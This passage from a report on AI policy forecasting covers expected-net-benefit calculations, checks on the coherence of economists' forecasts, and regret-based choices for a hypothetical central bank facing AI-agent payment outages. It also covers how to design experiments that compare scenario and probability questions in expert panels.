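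The method also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters when a proposal's break-even probability falls between competing estimates of the risk. After eight weeks of argument, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose a measure would avert $5 trillion of losses if the catastrophe came. If it cost $1 billion, it would break even at a probability of 0.02%, so both groups should support it. If it cost $100 billion, it would break even at 2%, so the choice would depend on which group is right, and no track record can settle that.

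Larger stakes make this worse. If the loss is the whole human future, the break-even probability is close to zero for almost any cost, so almost every proposal passes. Sarma and colleagues warn that the same reasoning can justify nearly any amount of precautionary spending, while the losses from that spending, such as useful research that nobody starts, are hard to count. Expected net benefit therefore works well for judging proposals about payment outages but poorly for extinction, where a small change in the guessed probability outweighs everything else in the calculation.

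### Checking that the numbers fit together

An expert who gives a probability for each scenario, an estimate within each and an unconditional forecast has answered the same question twice. As in the conditional trees, the unconditional forecast should equal the average of the scenario estimates, weighted by the scenario probabilities. If it doesn't, the central bank's decision will depend on which answer it uses.

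The Forecasting Research Institute published enough data to try this on its economists as a group. Their forecasts of annual growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked), weighted by the average probabilities they gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress, come to 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.5 + 0.140 × 3.2, or 2.4%.

| Median economist's forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated with no assumption |
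|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Economic growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Workers' share of output, % | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 54.3 |

Two of the three forecasts fit well, but the productivity forecast does not. The economists' stated figure is the same as their figure for slow progress, although they gave faster progress a 61% chance.

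That doesn't prove that any economist was inconsistent, because the rule applies to averages and these are medians. Imagine three economists who all expect growth of 2% without rapid progress and 4% with it. Two give rapid progress a 10% chance and the third gives it 70%. If each is consistent, their unconditional forecasts are 2.2%, 2.2% and 3.4%, with a median of 2.2%. But their average probability of rapid progress is 30%, and weighting the median conditional forecasts by that average gives 2.6%.

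In the real survey this explains little of the gap, since weighting by the median probabilities instead of the average ones still gives about 2.4%. However, each economist's own answer was also a median, and a modest chance of a boom raises a forecaster's average more than their median. Rounding may also have contributed to the gap, and the economists may have started from the recent figure of 1.94% and adjusted too little.

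A weaker check works even for medians, because an unconditional forecast can't lie outside the range of the scenario forecasts. Below the lowest of the three scenario medians, each scenario has less than half its probability, so any mixture of the scenarios does too. The researchers treated violations as clear logical errors, and this was their only reason for deleting an answer.

They also ran six other checks for problems such as typing errors, effects in the opposite direction from nearly everyone else's, and job categories that added up to more than 100%. They emailed the experts whose answers raised a flag, invited them to look again, and told them they could keep an unusual answer if they meant it. Most changes were small. For example, the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. After the revisions, the researchers still had to drop three of the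 69 economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and six of their forecasts for labour force participation.

The curves that the researchers fitted for their variance decomposition also sometimes implied a negative variance for the scenarios without rapid progress, which is impossible. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3 points in that scenario and 2 points overall. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so rapid progress alone contributes 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, to a total of only 4, and the other scenarios would need a negative variance to make up the difference.

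The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between 11% and 21% of the economists' curves were incoherent in this way, depending on the question, but the detailed figures in its appendix range from about 6% to 16%. Some of these economists may have held inconsistent beliefs, while others may have given sensible answers that the chosen type of curve fitted badly. The researchers can't tell these cases apart.

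A central bank with a dozen experts can do simpler checks before they go home:

- The three probabilities should add up to 100%.
- An expert who is asked separately about an outage of at least one day should answer 20%, the sum of 15% and 5%.
- No measure can avert more than the whole loss, so an expert who expects a week-long outage to cost $60 billion can't also expect the ban to avert $80 billion.

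When two of an expert's answers conflict, the expert should choose which to change, because a facilitator who corrects the arithmetic without asking may discard the answer the expert thought about more carefully.

### Two forecasts of rapid progress

An expert can be consistent and still be wrong about the odds, and for AI the odds are changing. The economists' 14%, which dates from February 2026 at the latest, is the chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would most often choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI at that time.

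The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a long way since then. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leaders, for the Automated Coder milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

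Twelve weeks later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they had changed their minds. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, the most bullish of them had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The new forecasts depend heavily on this estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

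The two forecasts do not directly contradict each other. The economists' rapid scenario includes robots that can cope with any home, and a company could automate its research without having such robots. The 14% also accounts for the chance that governments slow AI down, which Lifland and colleagues set aside. And the economists answered months earlier. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of its survey to a second panel, whose median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The difference could come from who took part or from what happened between the surveys.

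The second panel's other answers had hardly changed. Its median economist forecast growth of 3.0% a year under rapid progress, compared with 3.3% in the main survey. Estimates of what would happen in a scenario seem to go out of date more slowly than estimates of how likely the scenario is, so an organiser can benefit from keeping the two separate. The central bank can store the panel's estimates of losses averted, update the probabilities in the formula every few months, and reconvene the panel only when the scenario itself is out of date.

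### Measures that do acceptably either way

The central bank might still have to choose while the economists and the AI Futures Project disagree. Suppose its staff think a week-long outage has a 2% chance if AI progress is slow or moderate and a 12% chance if it is rapid, because banks would hand more of their payments to agents. A one-day outage has a 15% chance in either case. These figures are invented too, and the net benefits are again in billions of dollars.

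| Measure | Expected net benefit, slower AI | Expected net benefit, rapid AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.35 |
| Incident reporting | 0.03 | 0.43 | 3.92 |
| Required fallback system | −0.1 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| Ban on agents | −3.65 | 4.35 | 3.68 |

*Regret* is the difference between a measure's result and the best result available in the same future. In this table, the fallback system is never the best choice, but its regret is always small. Choosing the measure whose largest regret is smallest is one way to find a policy that does acceptably under both forecasts, and this doesn't require a probability for rapid progress.

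The bank can also ask how likely rapid progress would have to be to change its choice. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the overall chance of a week-long outage is 0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 12%, or 3.4%. With a 50% chance, it is 7%. The fallback system is the best choice in both cases, and for any chance of rapid progress from 5% to about 70%. The bank can therefore make this decision without settling the disagreement between the economists and the AI Futures Project.

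Sarma and colleagues similarly think some policies are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. Others make sense only on a particular timetable, such as strict near-term safety rules or waiting to see what happens to jobs. For the second kind, they want officials to state the timetable they are assuming and decide when to revisit it. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities, so they also favour policies that would do some good even if the extreme risk turned out to be negligible.

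This approach tends to favour modest measures, such as adding technical expertise, which almost any government could use. A measure nobody regrets may still not help much in the worst case. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest timetables many of their preparations would not be ready in time. A policy can also look safe only because everyone rating it shares an assumption. Varying the odds of each scenario would not reveal the disagreement between the economists and the AI Futures Project over retraining, because they disagree about what the policy would do.

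The timing of a measure can make up for some of this. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security rules should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, before companies release it, while help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, though governments have to build the retraining centres and set aside the money years in advance. The researchers are wary of triggers that set off a policy automatically, because policy has changed little as AI has passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable.

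For the payment system, the bank could require the fallback now and draft the ban without enforcing it. Incident reporting, which looked like the weakest proposal, would then become more useful because it would show whether agents were becoming more dangerous. Suppose rapid progress has a 50% chance and the reports revealed in time whether it was happening. The bank could then rely on reporting alone if progress was slower and impose the ban if it was rapid. Counting the cost of the reports in both scenarios, the expected net benefit would be 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 4.15, or about $2.1 billion, against $1.4 billion for the fallback system. Real reports would be less clear, and banks might hide their worst incidents, but this approach would still be better than the fallback if those problems reduced its expected net benefit by less than $0.7 billion.

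## Testing which kind of question gives better proposals

A central bank that has followed every step so far still can't tell whether its panel would have written equally good proposals after a plain probability question. No published experiment on AI policy seems to have randomly assigned experts to a conditional scenario question or a probability question and compared their proposals. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, call experiments "extremely rare" in research on scenario planning, although planners have at least 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios. Two similar studies on other subjects suggest what such a test might find.

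### Fisheries and freight

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and an uncertain future. Participants explored many strategies with software that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose ones that did well across the whole range of futures. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst cases.

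This is a point in favour of scenarios, but the participants chose among strategies rather than writing proposals. They also considered a range of futures, whereas a conditional scenario question asks experts to assume one.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that came closer to asking experts to assume a single future. The researchers ran three workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on real investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. In the first two, experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, and the expert spent the morning discussing that scenario and judging the investments within it.

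In the second workshop, 288 of 404 judgments changed after that morning. When the group in a scenario had found an investment useful, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53%. Experts who had started out certain changed only about 37% of their judgments. The choice of hypothesis therefore seems to shift advice towards whatever suits that hypothesis, except among experts who are already certain.

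In the afternoon, the experts heard about all the scenarios. In the third workshop, experts were asked how flexible each investment should be, and the share of answers that favoured committing to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%.

The agencies needed advice from every expert, so the workshops had no control group. People often change an answer when asked twice, and nobody knows how many of the 288 changes would have happened without a scenario. The statistical tests also treated each judgment as independent, although only a few dozen experts made them, so the results are less certain than they look.

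### Four groups

A better test would randomly assign experts to four groups.

| | Organiser chooses the hypotheses | Experts choose the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability question | Estimate how likely the organiser's event is, then propose measures | Estimate how likely the experts' event is, then propose measures |
| Conditional scenario question | Assume the organiser's event has happened, then propose measures | Assume the experts' event has happened, then propose measures |

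The probability groups have to propose measures too, or there would be nothing to compare. Every group should answer the same second question, such as "What should the central bank do, and what should it have in place beforehand?" Every group should also read an equally detailed description of the event, or the conditional groups might do better only because they had read a page about how payments fail. The probability groups would still estimate the chance of any halt of at least seven days, since a detailed story would distort their answer.

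A week before the test, each expert names the event that would most change their advice. The organiser writes four hypotheses, draws four more at random from the experts' suggestions, and has one editor put all eight into the same format. With only one hypothesis from each source, any difference in the proposals could come from the particular hypotheses rather than from how they were chosen.

All the experts then work alone for the same length of time, perhaps 90 minutes including any probability estimate. The organiser also needs to set the same rule on AI assistants for everyone, or the test may compare the assistants instead of the questions.

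Before anyone scores the proposals, an assistant should put them into a common format and remove clues to the question each expert answered, such as "although this is unlikely" and "now that payments have stopped". A trigger such as "when a supplier reports repeated payments" should stay, because removing it would lower the score that the test compares. It reveals little if all the groups read about the supplier. To check for missed clues, scorers can guess which question each expert answered. If they are right much more than half the time, some clues remain.

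### Six points for specificity

A proposal's specificity score is the number of these it includes: an actor, an action, a trigger, a deadline, a cost and a measurable result. The first proposal below is typical of vague advice, and the second is the duty-officer proposal from the first section.

| | "The central bank should make payments more resilient before AI agents become widespread." | "From January 2027, the central bank should cut off any AI agent whose payments triple within an hour, with a paid duty officer to carry it out." |
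|---|---|---|
| Actor | 1 | 1 |
| Action | 0: "more resilient" could mean anything | 1 |
| Trigger | 0 | 1 |
| Deadline | 0: nobody can say when agents become widespread | 1 |
| Cost | 0 | 0: "paid" is not an amount |
| Measurable result | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

The second proposal would score six if it added that the officer costs $1 million a year and must disconnect the agent within ten minutes in every drill.

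Scorers should check whether a proposal states a cost, but not whether the figure is right. When Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) rated how expensive various AI policies would be, from low to high or unworkable, in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, their agreement averaged only 0.48 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Members of the public had suggested the policies, each naming who would act and what they would do, such as news publishers labelling AI-assisted content, and a proposal in that format would earn two points out of six.

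A high score doesn't make a proposal good. The duty officer scores four but would have nothing to do if no agent ever failed.

### Scoring the other criteria

To measure variety, two people who don't know which group each proposal came from can sort all the proposals into piles of similar measures. The organiser then counts how many piles each group's proposals reach, using the same number of proposals from each group. To judge whether a proposal addresses the real problem, scorers can read the hypothesis and rate from 1 to 5 how much the measure would have reduced the damage. They can then read about a flood, a power cut and an ordinary year, and count the cases in which the measure would still be worth having.

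Testing whether an expert's proposals are independent of the organiser's views requires a record of those views made beforehand. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to compare the two. It compares how a person and a group would divide the same budget, and scores their similarity as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. The organiser and an expert could each divide 100 points among four kinds of measure and be scored the same way.

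| | Offline payments | Limits on agents | Monitoring | Rules for suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Expert | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Difference | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The differences add up to 80, so the similarity is 60. A single score of 60 is weak evidence of steering, because an expert may agree with the organiser for good reasons. But if the groups that received the organiser's hypotheses average 75 and the others average 55, the hypotheses have probably steered the experts. The budget covers only the kinds of measure that the organiser lists, so scorers should also count proposals that match none of the organiser's.

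If the tests on the five criteria are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The organiser should therefore publish the plan in advance and name one main measure. Specificity is a good choice because it is the easiest to score.

### How many experts

The number of experts depends on how small a difference the organiser wants to detect. Call that difference d, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed on each side of the comparison is roughly

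n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 experts in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175. If specificity scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, half a standard deviation is 0.7 points, the same as seven in ten experts each gaining a point by adding a deadline they would otherwise have left out.

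With 32 experts in each of the four groups, 64 answer each type of question and 64 receive hypotheses from each source, so the same 128 people serve for both comparisons. Testing whether the advantage of the conditional scenario question depends on who chose the hypotheses takes about four times as many experts, around 500, if the difference to be detected is half a standard deviation.

AI panels usually have a few dozen members. Even an experiment that split the Forecasting Research Institute's 69 economists into two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Recruiting enough experts is harder than paying them. At the Institute's rate of $100 an hour, two hours from each of 128 experts would cost $25,600. Five central banks could each recruit 26 experts, use identical forms and pool the results. Derbyshire and colleagues also recommend running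 the same experiment in several contexts, because the effects of scenario planning may depend on the organisation and the participants.

Group discussion would raise the number of experts needed, because people who have talked to each other give similar answers. If experts are in groups of m and scores within a group have a correlation of r, the organiser needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many experts. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.2 times as many, or about 280 instead of 128.

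### Asking every expert both questions

An organiser who can't find 128 experts could ask each expert both questions. Some people write precise proposals whatever the question, and comparing each expert's two scores removes these differences between people. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 across experts, about 34 experts are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the questions, and about 90 are enough to detect a difference of 0.3.

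If each expert answers both kinds of question, the first answer may affect the second. An expert who has spent 45 minutes imagining a payment halt will still have it in mind when answering the probability question, and may repeat the same proposals. The organiser can reduce this risk by using two different events, such as a payment halt and a power grid failure, and randomising both the order of the questions and which event goes with which question.

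A habit of thinking in concrete details could still carry over from one event to another. To check for this, the organiser should compare only the experts' first answers. If the difference between question types is much bigger there than in the full data, the second answers are suspect. But with 34 experts, that leaves only 17 on each side, which is too few for a firm conclusion. This design saves on recruitment but could give a result nobody can interpret, so it suits a first trial better than a final test.

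### Do expert scorers agree?

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first working alone, then revising their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The study measured how often researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same one of two proposals.

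Before discussion they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments the researchers were very confident in after discussion. It was an estimated 77% for the final set of 92 pairs, which also had to have a clear gap between the scores.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why scorers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17%, somebody had misread the proposal. Scorers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and one reader of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

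The study scored research proposals on overall quality. Scorers should agree much more easily on whether a proposal contains a date than on whether it is good. An organiser who also wants to compare quality can't copy the study's filtering, because discarding the proposals that scorers found hard to score might remove more from one group than from another.

Adding scorers is the better remedy. Suppose 40% of the variation in one person's scores reflects real differences between proposals and the rest is noise. An organiser then needs 64 / 0.4, or 160 experts on each side, to detect an effect that 64 could detect with perfect scoring. Averaging four independent scorers raises the 40% to about 73%, which reduces the number needed to 88 on each side.

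Scorers can also agree and be wrong. Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* collected forecasts from 863 academic experts on policies tested in seven large randomised experiments. Only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies had worked better. Even an expert panel's usefulness ratings are therefore weak evidence that a measure would work.

### Rehearsing with simulated experts

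Simulated panels cost little and are always available. In Ross and Ross (2026), *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, one language model plays five experts on Germany's energy transition. The experts are instructed to argue and not agree too quickly, and the model keeps a full transcript. An organiser can change a sentence in the question and run the panel again, which is impossible with real experts.

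The simulated experts may still agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget to produce real disagreement. An organiser who used simulated experts to estimate the spread of scores would probably underestimate it and recruit too few people.

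The proposals may also look better than they are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that researchers later published. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. A language model can easily fill in all six boxes of the specificity score, so simulated experts could score close to six whichever question they answer.

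Models can't yet replace the scorers either. On Baig and colleagues' 92 pairs, the best model matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

A simulated panel is still useful for finding an ambiguous instruction, a box on the form that nobody understands or a clue that the assistant forgot to remove. It can't show how much the conditional scenario question helps people, partly because some of the expected benefit comes from overcoming their reticence. Klein's premortem gives people permission to criticise a plan in front of colleagues, which a simulated expert doesn't need. The central bank could try the forms on a dozen of its own staff to get a rough idea of how widely real scores vary.
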